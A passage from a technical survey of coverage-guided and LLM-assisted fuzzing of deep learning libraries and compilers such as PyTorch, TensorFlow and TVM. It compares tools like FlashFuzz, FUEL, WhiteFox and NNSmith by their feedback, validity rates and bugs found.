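In principle, coverage feedback could guide a fuzzer through these checks one at a time, as it did from "zz" to "hi". FlashFuzz, the fuzzer by Qin and colleagues, doesn't use feedback this way because it discards any input that raises an exception, even one that passed more checks than its parent. It therefore needs another way to produce inputs that satisfy the constraints.

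### How FlashFuzz turns bytes into tensors

FlashFuzz uses libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer that mutates strings of bytes. Each API needs a harness, a small program that turns those bytes into a valid call. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes the harness in C++ from the API's documentation, a template and helper functions for reading data types and shapes. FlashFuzz then compiles the harness and checks that it calls the right API. If it doesn't, FlashFuzz describes the problem to the model and prompts it to try again.

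The harness for `torch.fmod`, which computes remainders, reads one input as follows:

| Bytes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x13 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | Data type 7, which is float32 |
| 0x0A | 10 mod 4 = 2 | Two dimensions |
| Next 8 bytes | Two numbers, each mod 16 | Sizes 3 and 4 |
| Next 48 bytes | Twelve numbers of 4 bytes each | The elements |

If libFuzzer changes the second byte from 0x0A to 0x0B, the remainder becomes 3 and the tensor gains a dimension. The harness reads the third size from the four bytes that used to hold the first element, and the remaining elements each move up one place. In Qin and colleagues' example, this size is 2, so the tensor has shape (3, 4, 2) and needs 24 elements instead of 12. If libFuzzer instead changes the first byte from 0x13 to 0x14, the data type becomes int8, a one-byte integer type, and the twelve elements take up 12 bytes instead of 48.

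For Conv2D, the harness uses a remainder to pick one of the six allowed data types. It gives both tensors four dimensions and sets the outer strides to 1, whatever the bytes contain. It also copies the number of channels from the image to the filter.

FlashFuzz limits each input to 128 bytes and fills any missing elements with 1. In the `fmod` example, the type and shape take 10 bytes, which leaves room for 29 different float32 values. Small inputs keep tests fast, but FlashFuzz may be unable to trigger faults that need large tensors or many different values.

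### Other sources of valid calls

Earlier tools got their valid calls from recordings, documentation or source code. FreeFuzz, described in *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022), runs code from library documentation, developers' tests and published models, and records the arguments that each API receives. It then mutates their types and values. It collected usable records for 1,158 APIs and found 49 bugs. A recorded call is only one example of valid arguments, so a mutation can easily break a rule that the example happened to obey. DeepREL, from *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022), reuses the inputs of one API on related ones and checks whether their results agree.

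DocTer extracts rules from documentation by looking for recurring patterns in the wording of parameter descriptions (*Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers*, 2023). Only some APIs have documentation detailed enough for this (*Deep Learning Library Testing*, 2024). DocTer also handles one parameter at a time, according to Naziri and colleagues, so it cannot express a rule that two parameters must have matching shapes.

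*ACETest* (2023) analyses the library's source code. It works back from the code that raises errors to the arguments that would trigger them, then uses a constraint solver to find arguments that avoid them. PathFinder records which branches each input takes as the library runs and infers an approximate condition for each path. Both have trouble with checks inside loops and several function calls deep, such as the shape rule for addition.

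TitanFuzz has language models write short programs that call an API. Because the models were trained on so much existing code, the programs often follow the API's rules even though the models aren't given them. TitanFuzz compares the programs' results on different hardware, but it does not use coverage or error messages to guide the next test.

Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, uses a language model to propose formal rules, keeps those that hold for inputs known to be valid, and uses a solver to generate new inputs from them. On PyTorch, 97.9% of its inputs were valid, compared with 43.2% for TitanFuzz. But its branch coverage was not significantly higher than TitanFuzz's or ACETest's, presumably because many valid calls run the same code. Rules can still help a generator that starts with none. In *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (2025), adding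 API constraints to an existing test generator raised its average branch coverage from 33.4% to 38.6%.

Validity rates from different papers are hard to compare. TitanFuzz's rate on PyTorch is 43% according to Naziri and colleagues, 61% according to Qin and colleagues, and 90% in a third comparison, discussed below. The tests used different sets of APIs, and Qin and colleagues gave TitanFuzz a newer language model.

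### FlashFuzz against three earlier tools

FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch APIs and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow operations. Most of the other harnesses failed to compile. Qin and colleagues then ran each tool for ten minutes per API and compared FlashFuzz with one other tool at a time, on the APIs that both supported. They counted crashes on newer versions of the libraries than they used for the other measurements.

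| Library | Rival | Inputs, in millions (rival / FlashFuzz) | Valid inputs (rival / FlashFuzz) | Distinct crashes (rival / FlashFuzz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | ACETest | 9.3 / 158.0 | 53% / 66% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | PathFinder | 58.3 / 270.1 | 62% / 63% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | TitanFuzz | 0.2 / 244.4 | 61% / 66% | 1 / 17 |
| TensorFlow | ACETest | 38.5 / 39.0 | 39% / 95% | 3 / 21 |
| TensorFlow | PathFinder | 20.4 / 34.7 | 18% / 95% | 5 / 16 |
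| TensorFlow | TitanFuzz | 0.1 / 59.3 | 54% / 92% | 13 / 25 |

Qin and colleagues report that FlashFuzz's branch coverage was up to 101% to 213% higher than its rivals'. On TensorFlow, however, its lead over TitanFuzz was marginal throughout, as was its lead over ACETest after three minutes. FlashFuzz still found many more crashes than either, so coverage does not explain the difference in crashes. TitanFuzz used only about one input for every 535 of FlashFuzz's, yet it found 13 TensorFlow crashes, twelve of which FlashFuzz missed.

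In a campaign of eight hours per API, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had confirmed 41 and fixed eight. One was in `torch.combinations`, which lists the ways to choose a given number of items. Asked for all selections of ten from eleven numbers, with repeats allowed, it should return 184,756 results. Instead it hangs, because it first builds all 11¹⁰ ordered selections, about 26 billion. The same code works on shorter selections, so a test can cover it without revealing the fault.

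### The missing run without coverage

Qin and colleagues also ran an ablation on 100 APIs per library, removing the documentation or the helper functions from the language model's instructions. They chose some of these APIs because FlashFuzz had already made them crash.

| Removed | PyTorch: valid inputs / branches / crashes | TensorFlow: valid inputs / branches / crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% / 2,501 / 2 | 93% / 1,336 / 9 |
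| Documentation | 34% / 1,985 / 2 | 61% / 593 / 9 |
| Helper functions | 77% / 1,140 / 0 | 76% / 581 / 0 |
| Both | 24% / 420 / 0 | 54% / 356 / 1 |

Without the helper functions, more of the PyTorch inputs were valid, but they covered less than half as many branches. A high validity rate can therefore just mean that the harness makes easy calls. Without documentation, TensorFlow coverage also fell by more than half, but the number of crashes stayed the same.

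The FlashFuzz study is good evidence for fast fuzzing with well-made harnesses, but it does not show how much coverage feedback adds, because it did not include a run with the same harnesses and the feedback switched off. FlashFuzz differs from the fuzzers it was compared with in its harnesses, its speed and its use of coverage, and any of these could account for its results. On PyTorch it ran over a thousand times as many inputs as TitanFuzz, and random bytes fed through the same harnesses at that speed might have found many of the same crashes.

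### Three kinds of feedback in FUEL

A harness for a single API cannot reveal faults that appear only when several operations are combined. FUEL, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, has a language model write small neural networks that combine operations. It runs each network in two ways: directly, one operation at a time, and through the library's compiler. The outcome determines the feedback:

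- If both runs succeed and agree, FUEL collects the lines of code they covered and asks for a test that reaches new ones.
- If the results differ or only one run fails, it writes a bug report and asks for a test that might trigger a similar bug.
- If both runs fail, it treats the test as invalid and uses the error message to repair it.

In FUEL, one language model summarises this feedback and suggests what to try next, and another writes the test. For example, when a two-dimensional pooling operation gave wrong results after compilation, the first model suggested trying the three-dimensional version, which was also faulty. In one campaign, FUEL repaired 121 of 228 invalid tests. Of the repaired tests, 32 reached new code and two exposed new bugs.

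Coverage also influences which operations FUEL includes. It gives each operation a value based on the number of times it has used the operation (x), the exceptions that followed (y) and the new lines covered (z):

```
value = 0.5/(0.5 + x) + 0.5/e^y + 0.5 − e^(−z/100)
```

FUEL gives an unused operation a value of 1. After ten uses that raise no exception and cover no new lines of code, the value drops to about 0.05. If those ten uses covered 200 new lines, the value is 0.91, so FUEL remains likely to choose the operation again.

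Unlike Qin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did test their fuzzer without coverage feedback. Each version generated 1,000 tests for PyTorch.

| Version | Bugs | Lines covered | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FUEL | 6 | 96,405 | 79.3% |
| Without coverage | 5 | 90,540 | 80.5% |
| Without bug reports | 2 | 95,398 | 78.9% |
| Without error messages | 4 | 95,807 | 80.1% |
| Without summaries | 1 | 92,009 | 73.0% |
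| Without the choice of operations | 2 | 88,201 | 84.9% |

Coverage feedback mainly raised coverage, and feedback on bugs mainly increased the number of bugs found. The bug counts are so small that finding one fewer could easily be chance. The bug reports also steer FUEL towards bugs that closely resemble known ones, and some of these may share a cause with the known bugs.

A 24-hour comparison casts further doubt on coverage as a measure of success. TitanFuzz covered slightly more lines of PyTorch than FUEL (98,487 to 97,195) but found no new bugs, while FUEL found eight. TitanFuzz mostly tests operations one at a time, which can execute a lot of code without creating the combinations of operations that fail. FUEL is slow, taking about 24 seconds per test, but its developers have used it to find and report 104 bugs, 93 of which the library developers confirmed.

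### Which code to count

A tester has to rebuild the library with instrumentation to record coverage in the C++ code, and must decide which parts to include. Qin and colleagues count branches in the kernels only. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) leaves out PyTorch's kernels and instruments the code around them. FUEL uses a tool that counts lines of Python. This suits PyTorch's compiler, much of which is written in Python, but it leaves out the C++ kernels. An increase of 1,000 in one of these measures can't be used to infer how the others changed.

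Even long runs leave most of a library's code uncovered. The fuzzer in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) covered 25% of PyTorch's lines and 27% of TensorFlow's in 12 hours.

### Code that runs on the GPU

Ordinary instrumentation records only what happens on the CPU. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) gives the example of a GPU kernel that adds two lists of numbers and runs extra code if a sum exceeds one million. The CPU code that starts the kernel is the same either way, so a fuzzer that observes only the CPU gets no signal to keep the first input that reaches the extra code.

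The fuzzer cuFuzz inserts instrumentation into the GPU's machine code while the program runs. This also works on closed-source libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which supplies many neural network operations. Thousands of GPU threads may execute the same code, so cuFuzz sorts execution counts into much coarser buckets than AFL does. Its highest bucket starts at 65,536.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis ran cuFuzz with and without GPU coverage on 14 programs. On the five that use closed-source libraries, it found 9% to 289% more transitions in the GPU code with GPU coverage. On the nine open-source programs, ordinary AFL++ did as well or better. Their kernels were simple, and the CPU branches already gave a good indication of what the GPU would do. GPU instrumentation also cuts the number of tests per second by 67%, while CPU instrumentation has little effect on speed, so Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis recommend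 turning off GPU coverage when the whole program can be recompiled.

Fuzzers for GPU code also need a better way to detect faults than watching for crashes, because a kernel that reads one element past the end of an array often keeps running normally. Tools called sanitizers catch such errors by checking every memory access, but they are slow and cannot run in the same process as the coverage tool. cuFuzz runs them separately and uses coverage to limit these slow checks to inputs that reached new code. cuFuzz found 43 new bugs, three of them in cuDNN.

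*CuFuzz* (2026), a different tool despite the name, translates GPU programs into CPU programs so that ordinary fuzzers can measure their coverage. It found 122 issues, including 67 hangs. This approach requires the program's code, and faults specific to GPU hardware may not appear in the CPU version.

### Checks made in Python

A fuzzer that directly calls an inner layer of a library skips the checks in the layers above it. TensorFlow makes some of its checks only in Python, so FlashFuzz, which calls the C++ code, can crash an operation with arguments that no Python user could pass. Skipping these checks may also inflate FlashFuzz's validity rates of over 90% on TensorFlow, because an input counts as valid if the C++ code does not reject it.

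Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis measured a similar effect on GPU programs. Fuzzing individual kernels found 6 of 14 GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms. Fuzzing whole programs found all 14 with no false alarms, partly because some bugs depend on how the CPU and GPU code interact.

Qin and colleagues therefore reported a bug only if they could reproduce it from Python. Checking each suspected bug took them 10 to 30 minutes, much of it spent turning the fuzzer's bytes into a short Python program. Fuzzing through Python avoids this work and also tests the Python layer, but measuring coverage then adds more overhead.

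### How different two results may be

Many library bugs produce a wrong number instead of a crash. A common oracle runs the same operation on the CPU and the GPU and compares the results. Small differences are normal because computers round after each step and the two kernels may add numbers in a different order. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

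Fuzzers therefore allow some tolerance. They usually accept two results *a* and *b* if:

```
|a − b| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |b|
```

FlashFuzz compares results using an absolute tolerance of 0.001 and a relative tolerance of 0.01. FUEL, which compares direct and compiled runs, started with 0.001 for both. If one run gives 100.0 and the other 100.5, FlashFuzz allows a difference of about 1.0 and accepts the results, whereas FUEL, with its initial tolerances, allows only about 0.1 and reports a bug. Both accept 0.0001 and 0.0009 as matching, although one is nine times the other.

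PyTorch's developers rejected four of the 25 reports from FlashFuzz, either because the behaviour matched the documentation or because they considered the difference between CPU and GPU acceptable. They also rejected five FUEL reports because the differences were too small, and suggested a higher tolerance, which Yang and colleagues adopted. A higher tolerance saves developers' time but hides real small errors.

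In some disagreements, one device returns a result and the other raises an error. For example, Naziri and colleagues found a TensorFlow normalisation operation that ran on the CPU with one of its parameters set to −1 but failed on the GPU, because cuDNN requires that parameter to be at least 0.01.

Test oracles need to handle NaN separately. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested 16 correct GPU kernels and 10 with planted bugs. When the inputs included infinity and NaN, the oracle reported failures in 94% of the tests on correct kernels because it treated any NaN in the output as an error, even if the reference kernel also returned NaN. The same inputs exposed the planted bugs in 99% of tests, but this figure is inflated for the same reason.

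Choosing unusual sizes worked better. With sizes of 1, 3 and 7, Sarkar's tests caught the planted bugs 78% of the time without a false alarm, compared with 64% for sizes of 128, 256 and 512. Two faulty softmax kernels passed every test at the larger sizes but failed 100% and 62% of the tests at the smaller ones. GPU kernels process data in blocks and must ignore any unused positions in the last block. A size that fills its blocks exactly leaves no unused positions, so it cannot reveal a mistake in handling them. The kernel may execute the same instructions for both kinds of size. In that case, a simple rule would make a fuzzer include unusual sizes that coverage would not lead it to.

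### Silent bugs

Comparing results across hardware catches only some of the bugs that don't cause a crash. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides these silent bugs into nine types, including wrong outputs, wrong gradients, misleading messages, slow performance and models that change when saved and reloaded. Most types have no general oracle, because the correct behaviour depends on the operation.

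The tool TransFuzz takes its oracles from old bug reports. For each report, a language model extracts the faulty API, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way to detect it. TransFuzz then looks for APIs with similar functions and uses a language model to adapt the test to them. One old report described a function that checks whether Nvidia GPUs support a certain number format. On a computer without a GPU, the function raised an error instead of returning "false". TransFuzz found a similar fault in the corresponding function for Intel hardware.

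TransFuzz's feedback is whether its last tests found a bug. It tests the ten most similar APIs first and continues with the next ten only if it finds a new bug in at least one of them. Whenever it finds a new bug in an API, it also adds the ten APIs closest to that one.

An oracle adapted from an old bug report can flag correct code. One old report concerned a multiplication that gave different results for *a* × *b* and *b* × *a*. Applied to remainders, the same test reports a bug in correct code, since 7 mod 3 is 1 and 3 mod 7 is 3. Asking a language model whether a reported bug was real helped little, since 31% of the cases it accepted were real, compared with 28% of all the cases it examined. TransFuzz therefore records what happens during the test and has the model make three separate checks. The model compares the symptoms with those in the old report, determines whether correct code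 would also trigger the oracle, and applies the reasons the original behaviour counted as a bug.

TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. Of these, 48 were crashes. The other 31 were silent bugs, all of them in PyTorch. Some of the silent bugs are closely related, and seven are only misleading messages. But 23 had been in the library for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. Many involve settings, messages or other logic that behaves the same way on both kinds of hardware, so both give the same wrong result.

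## What can a fuzzer observe inside a deep learning compiler?

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, using a kernel written and compiled in advance for each operation. A deep learning compiler instead generates new code for the whole model, so it can merge and reorder operations and adapt the code to a particular chip. Popular examples are TVM, XLA (for TensorFlow) and Inductor (for PyTorch). A fuzzer can measure these compilers' code coverage, as it can for libraries. But many of their branches run only when the model contains a particular arrangement of operations, and a mistake in such a branch may change the model's results without crashing anything.

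### From a graph to machine code

The compiler first converts the model into a high-level intermediate representation, a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge is a tensor. A series of passes then rewrites the graph to make the model run faster. Next, the compiler converts the graph into a low-level representation by replacing the operations with loops that read and write memory. It applies more passes to these loops and then generates machine code. TVM has 61 passes for graphs and up to 58 for loops, according to *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022).

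Suppose a model adds 1 to each of four numbers and then applies ReLU. As loops, the two operations look like this:

```
for i from 0 to 3:  t[i] = x[i] + 1
for i from 0 to 3:  y[i] = max(t[i], 0)
```

Operator fusion merges them:

```
for i from 0 to 3:  y[i] = max(x[i] + 1, 0)
```

The result is the same, but the program no longer writes the intermediate tensor *t* to memory and reads it back. Because the number of steps is fixed, a later pass may unroll the loop, which means writing out its four steps one after another. If the number were a variable, the unrolling code would probably not run.

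### Code that needs a matching pattern

Some fusions apply only to specific operations. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *WhiteFox*, give the example of an Inductor optimisation that merges a permute, which reorders a tensor's dimensions, with a linear operation, which multiplies the tensor by a matrix of weights. In simplified form, it works as follows:

```
for each linear operation in the graph:
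    if its input comes from a permute:
        if the tensor has more than 2 dimensions
           and the permute swaps exactly the last 2:
            replace both operations with a fused one
```

For a tensor *x* of shape (2, 3, 4), different models get different distances into this code:

| Model | What happens |
|---|---|
| ReLU of *x* | The loop finds no linear operation |
| Linear operation on *x* | The first check fails |
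| Swap the first two dimensions, then linear | The second check fails |
| Swap the last two dimensions, then linear | The fusion runs |

Coverage feedback could reward each step down this table, but the fuzzer is unlikely to take those steps by chance. If it inserts one of 2,000 operations at random before the linear one and picks a random order for the three dimensions, the chance of the right permute is 1/2,000 × 1/6, or 1 in 12,000. Even then, the new model is invalid, because the linear operation needs rows of four numbers and the swap gives it rows of three. To keep the model valid, the fuzzer would have to change the weights in the same mutation.

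### Tzer: coverage of programs and passes

Tzer, the fuzzer that Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe in *Coverage-Guided Tensor Compiler Fuzzing with Joint IR-Pass Mutation*, avoids most of these shape rules by mutating TVM's low-level representation instead of the graph. It also mutates the sequence of passes, because the same program can exercise different compiler code when TVM applies different passes to it. Each corpus entry therefore holds a program, a pass sequence and a count of recent failures to reach new code. The loop is:

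1. Pick an entry at random.
2. If its count is below 5, mutate the program and compile it with the same passes. If this covers a new transition in the compiler, add the new program to the corpus and reset the count to 0. Otherwise, raise the count by 1.
3. If the count has reached 5, try a random new pass sequence on the old program. Keep the new sequence if it adds coverage, and reset the count either way.

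Three of Tzer's mutators insert, delete or replace parts of a program while keeping its types and variables consistent. Three others nest loops, add memory accesses or spread the work over several threads, because TVM's passes are designed to optimise these structures. To detect bugs, Tzer looks for crashes and unexpected exceptions, compares the optimised program's results with those of a barely optimised version, and checks whether the optimised program runs more slowly.

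Liu and colleagues ran Tzer and three other fuzzers for four hours each and counted the valid tests that reached new compiler code.

| Fuzzer | Method | Valid tests with new coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tzer | Mutates low-level programs and passes, with coverage feedback | 497 |
| TVMFuzz | Generates random low-level programs, without feedback | 331 |
| LEMON | Mutates whole models | 63 |
| LibFuzzer | Mutates the bytes of model files, with coverage feedback | 38 |

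TVMFuzz produced almost nine times as many useful tests as LibFuzzer, even though only LibFuzzer had coverage feedback, because TVMFuzz builds programs that TVM can read. Tzer combines coverage feedback with well-formed programs, and its coverage was 75% higher than TVMFuzz's. Tzer did about as well starting from an empty function as from 629 functions taken from real models, because small programs compile faster.

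Tzer found 49 new bugs, of which TVM's developers confirmed 37 and fixed 25. With program mutations alone, it detected 17 of the confirmed bugs, so mutating the passes as well more than doubled the total. TVMFuzz, the best of the other fuzzers, detected six. Adding coverage feedback to a basic version of Tzer helped it reach more code, but Liu and colleagues did not report how many bugs that version found with and without the feedback, so its effect on finding bugs is unknown.

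### Faults in code that is already covered

A compiler can execute a faulty optimisation many times without the data that exposes the fault. One pass in ONNXRuntime, Microsoft's software for running models, simplifies the product of two scaled matrices:

```
(a × A) · (b × B)   →   (a × b) × (A · B)
```

This avoids multiplying a whole matrix by a number. But if B is a 1 × 1 matrix, ONNXRuntime can wrongly treat it as the scaling factor *b* and build an illegal matrix multiplication. Matrices of other sizes also run the rewriting code, so once a fuzzer has covered that code, coverage feedback may not lead it to try a 1 × 1 matrix.

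Coverage is also a poor measure of how many optimisations a fuzzer has tested. In a 24-hour run on Inductor, the WhiteFox fuzzer triggered 41 of 61 optimisations, while TitanFuzz, the language-model fuzzer from the previous section, triggered four. But WhiteFox covered only 2% more lines (54,819 against 53,592). Much of a compiler's code runs for almost any model, so a fuzzer can reach several important optimisations without raising total coverage much.

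### WhiteFox: a record of triggered optimisations

WhiteFox tracks optimisations directly. Its developers add a statement at the start of each optimisation function to log the function's name, so the log shows which of these functions the compiler called during each test. If a function searches for its pattern itself, as in the permute example, a log entry shows only that the search began. The quality of the signal therefore depends on where the function checks for the pattern.

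Two language models write the tests. GPT-4 first reads the source code of an optimisation and describes, in a mix of English and pseudocode, what a deep learning model must contain to trigger it. For the permute example, the description requires the permute to come first and swap the last two dimensions. StarCoder, a smaller model that is cheaper to run, then writes ten tests from the description. WhiteFox runs them and adds up to three tests that triggered the optimisation to StarCoder's next prompt as examples. By default, it repeats this 100 times per optimisation.

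To choose the examples, WhiteFox keeps two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each successful test. It adds one to *a* whenever a test generated from that example triggers the optimisation, and one to *b* whenever such a test fails to. Both start at 1 when there is no earlier information. Before each batch, WhiteFox draws a random number for every example from the distribution Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and takes the three examples with the highest draws. Because the draws are random, an example with a lower average is still chosen sometimes. If seven of the first ten tests succeed, *a* becomes 8 and *b* becomes 4, so the average draw is 0.67. The seven successful tests become examples too, and each starts with the average *a* and *b* of the examples in the prompt that produced it.

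The next table shows how many optimisations each tool triggered with its default settings. NNSmith, the third tool, generates valid graphs and does not use the log.

| Compiler | Optimisations tested | WhiteFox | TitanFuzz | NNSmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Inductor | 61 | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| TensorFlow Lite | 13 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| XLA | 49 | 20 | 22 | 16 |

For XLA, Yang and colleagues left out optimisations longer than 400 lines because they did not fit into the language model's input. Many of the remaining optimisations match patterns common in ordinary models, so TitanFuzz could trigger them without reading the source code.

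WhiteFox found 101 bugs, including 92 that developers confirmed as new. In 37 cases the compiled model gave wrong results, and in 48 the compiler rejected a model that ran correctly without it. Of the 101 bugs, 79 were in PyTorch, and TitanFuzz and NNSmith could detect only 11 of these. Developers fixed 68 of the 79, and 47 of the fixes were in Inductor's optimisation code, which is good evidence that WhiteFox tests the code it targets.

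The log's contribution is harder to judge. Each version of WhiteFox generated 61,000 tests for Inductor. The full version produced 21,469 tests that triggered an optimisation, compared with 8,152 without feedback and 17,004 with feedback but randomly chosen examples. Feedback raised line coverage by about 6%. Yang and colleagues did not count bugs in this comparison, and a test that triggers a known optimisation again may differ very little from the last one.

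The log also doesn't show how close a test came to triggering an optimisation. WhiteFox keeps using its original prompt until a test triggers the optimisation, and for 20 of Inductor's optimisations none did. It triggered 39 optimisations with 100 tests per optimisation, and only two more with 1,000. WhiteFox therefore triggered most of these optimisations early, probably because of the descriptions of the source code, and the feedback mainly produced more tests for optimisations it could already trigger.

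It targets only bugs that match the chosen patterns. Yang and colleagues, who built the FUEL fuzzer, found a bug outside those patterns by multiplying the two outputs of `torch.frexp`, which splits each number into a decimal fraction and an integer exponent. PyTorch converts the mismatched types automatically when it runs the model directly, but the compiled version crashed.

### NNSmith: valid graphs from a constraint solver

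NNSmith does not use coverage or a log to choose its next test. It concentrates on generating graphs that are both valid and varied. For each operation, a person writes down the conditions its inputs must meet and a formula for the shape of its output. For pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with a single number, the rules for the height are:

```
window height ≤ input height + 2 × padding
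output height = floor((input height + 2 × padding − window height) / stride) + 1
```

NNSmith builds the graph one operation at a time and treats the sizes as unknowns. Suppose it chains three poolings with windows of height 2, a stride of 1 and no padding. Each pooling reduces the height by 1, so the third receives the original height minus 2. That must be at least 2 to fit the window, so the original height must be at least 4. Before adding the third pooling, NNSmith uses a constraint solver to check that such a height exists. NNSmith can also extend a graph backwards by replacing an input with an operation.

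The solver tends to choose the smallest allowed values, and tensors whose dimensions are all 1 make poor tests. One TVM bug appeared when a model added a tensor of shape (1, 1, 48) to the output of a convolution, but not when the shape was (1, 1, 1). NNSmith therefore restricts sizes to randomly chosen ranges such as 4 to 7 or 16 to 31, an idea its developers took from AFL's buckets for loop counts. If no solution fits all the ranges, it drops half of them at random and tries again. The ranges raised total coverage by at most 2.3%, but the version with ranges reached roughly twice as many branches that the other version missed as the version without them did.

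NNSmith found 72 new bugs in TVM, ONNXRuntime, Nvidia's TensorRT and PyTorch's export tool, and developers confirmed 58 of them. It covered 1.8 times as many branches of ONNXRuntime as the next best graph generator, but only 1.08 times as many in TVM. ONNXRuntime has over 130 source files for optimisations, many of which look for particular operations. The gain was smaller in TVM because its fusion depends on general properties, such as whether an operation handles each element separately, so even a small set of operations can exercise much of its code.

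### NeuRI: learning the rules from examples

Writing rules by hand is slow, and NNSmith supported only about 60 operations after its first year. *NeuRI* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) infers the rules from recorded calls. It runs the developers' own tests, records the shapes and settings in each call, and changes these slightly to get more valid and invalid examples. It then tries short arithmetic formulas until one fits all the examples. For example, the formula "height − window + 1" fits a pooling operation that turns heights of 3 and 5 into 2 and 4 with a window of 2, and a height of 5 into 3 with a window of 3.

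NeuRI learned rules for 620 of 681 PyTorch functions. Some are wrong outside the recorded examples but can still be useful. For one three-dimensional pooling operation, NeuRI learned a formula that fails for certain amounts of padding. The formula never produced an invalid model in four hours of fuzzing, possibly because the solver often sets the padding to zero, for which the formula is right. For functions without a rule, NeuRI can insert a recorded call if its shapes fit the graph.

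NeuRI covered 15% more PyTorch branches than NNSmith in four hours, although it ran a third as many tests and 1.1% of them were invalid. In four months it found 100 new bugs, 81 of which developers confirmed. Of the 62 PyTorch bugs it found by fuzzing, 39 needed more than one operation to trigger.

The inferred rules added little coverage, about 1.3% on PyTorch over a version that used only recorded calls and NNSmith's rules. Yet 17 of the 62 bugs depended on them. One was a compiler failure in a histogram function. Triggering it needed an input of shape (5, 6), which the solver supplied and none of the six recorded calls triggered the failure. A fuzzer guided by coverage might have given these rules too little weight.

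### Other ways to generate programs

Calling a general-purpose solver at each step takes time, so *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) uses a lighter solver specialised for graphs. This solver never undoes an earlier choice and can build larger models. MLIR-Smith generates programs for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers with several levels of intermediate representation.

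Most generators avoid invalid graphs because the compiler usually rejects them before any optimisation runs. HirGen also creates graphs that obviously break the rules, to check that the compiler reports the error properly. Accepting such a graph can be dangerous. The compiler did so in ten of the bugs WhiteFox found, and in five of those the compiled program read memory outside a tensor.

### Keeping NaN and infinity out of the results

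A valid graph can still be useless as a test if it produces NaN or infinity, because these values may hide an error earlier in the graph. If a faulty convolution returns 20 instead of 10 and the next operation raises it to the power of 40, the correct and faulty results are both infinite at 32-bit precision. Liu and colleagues found that 56.8% of NNSmith's graphs with 20 operations produced NaN or infinity when run with random inputs and weights.

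A model's final output can look normal even when an operation inside the model produced NaN or infinity. For example, ArgMax, which returns the position of the largest number, still returns an ordinary position if one of the numbers is NaN. Two correct implementations may treat NaN differently and return different positions, so comparing them can cause a false alarm. NNSmith therefore rejects a test if any operation in the graph, not just the last one, produces NaN or infinity.

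To find safe numbers, NNSmith runs the model and looks for the first operation that produces such a value. Each risky operation has a loss that is positive when its inputs are outside a safe range. For *x* to the power of *y*, one of the conditions is:

```
y × ln(x) ≤ 40        loss = max(y × ln(x) − 40, 0)
```

With *x* = 10 and *y* = 40, the result is 10⁴⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit number, and the loss is about 52. The gradient shows that lowering either number reduces the loss. At *x* = 8 and *y* = 39, the loss is still positive, but the result is about 1.7 × 10³⁵, which fits, so the search moves on to the next problem. If the numbers come from earlier operations, NNSmith follows the gradient back through the graph to the inputs and weights.

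Some operations can block this process because their gradient is zero, as ReLU's is for negative inputs. NNSmith substitutes a small artificial gradient that points in the right general direction. For graphs with ten operations, the search succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the graph. NNSmith uses feedback from running the model to make the test's results comparable, not to explore the compiler.

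Safe numbers do not remove legitimate rounding differences. Sigmoid approaches 1 for large inputs, and one correct version may return exactly 1 while another returns 0.9999999. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the results become 1 and 0. A tolerance like those used to compare CPU and GPU results would reject this difference unless it were loose enough to hide many real errors. NNSmith uses a high tolerance and also filters out known combinations such as sigmoid followed by rounding down.

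### Comparing guided and unguided fuzzers

The NNSmith study compares NNSmith on TVM with Tzer, which has the same first author, Jiawei Liu. NNSmith covered 1.4 times as many branches in total, even though only Tzer used coverage to choose its tests. Tzer still reached 461 branches that NNSmith missed, because some low-level operations never arise from a graph. The two tools work on different representations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. But it does show that a generator with good rules can cover more branches than a coverage-guided fuzzer.

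FUEL's developers included three of these tools in the 24-hour comparison described earlier, which used a PyTorch version from February 2025.

| Tool | Feedback used to choose tests | Tests | Valid | Lines covered | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | Coverage, bugs and errors | 3,587 | 78% | 97,195 | 8 |
| WhiteFox | Triggered optimisations | 7,651 | 52% | 88,390 | 1 |
| NNSmith | None | 103,248 | 100% | 87,922 | 1 |
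| NeuRI | None | 632,310 | 93% | 92,274 | 2 |

NeuRI ran 176 times as many tests as FUEL and found a quarter as many bugs, so speed and validity are not enough. But PyTorch's developers had already fixed many of the bugs that the three older tools could find, which gives a newer tool an advantage. FUEL also depends heavily on its language models. In separate runs of 1,000 tests, it found two bugs with a pair of small open models, six with its usual pair, and eight with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Without coverage feedback, it found five bugs instead of six. These counts are too low for either comparison to be precise, but the choice of model may matter more than coverage feedback.

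### Bugs in turning Python into a graph

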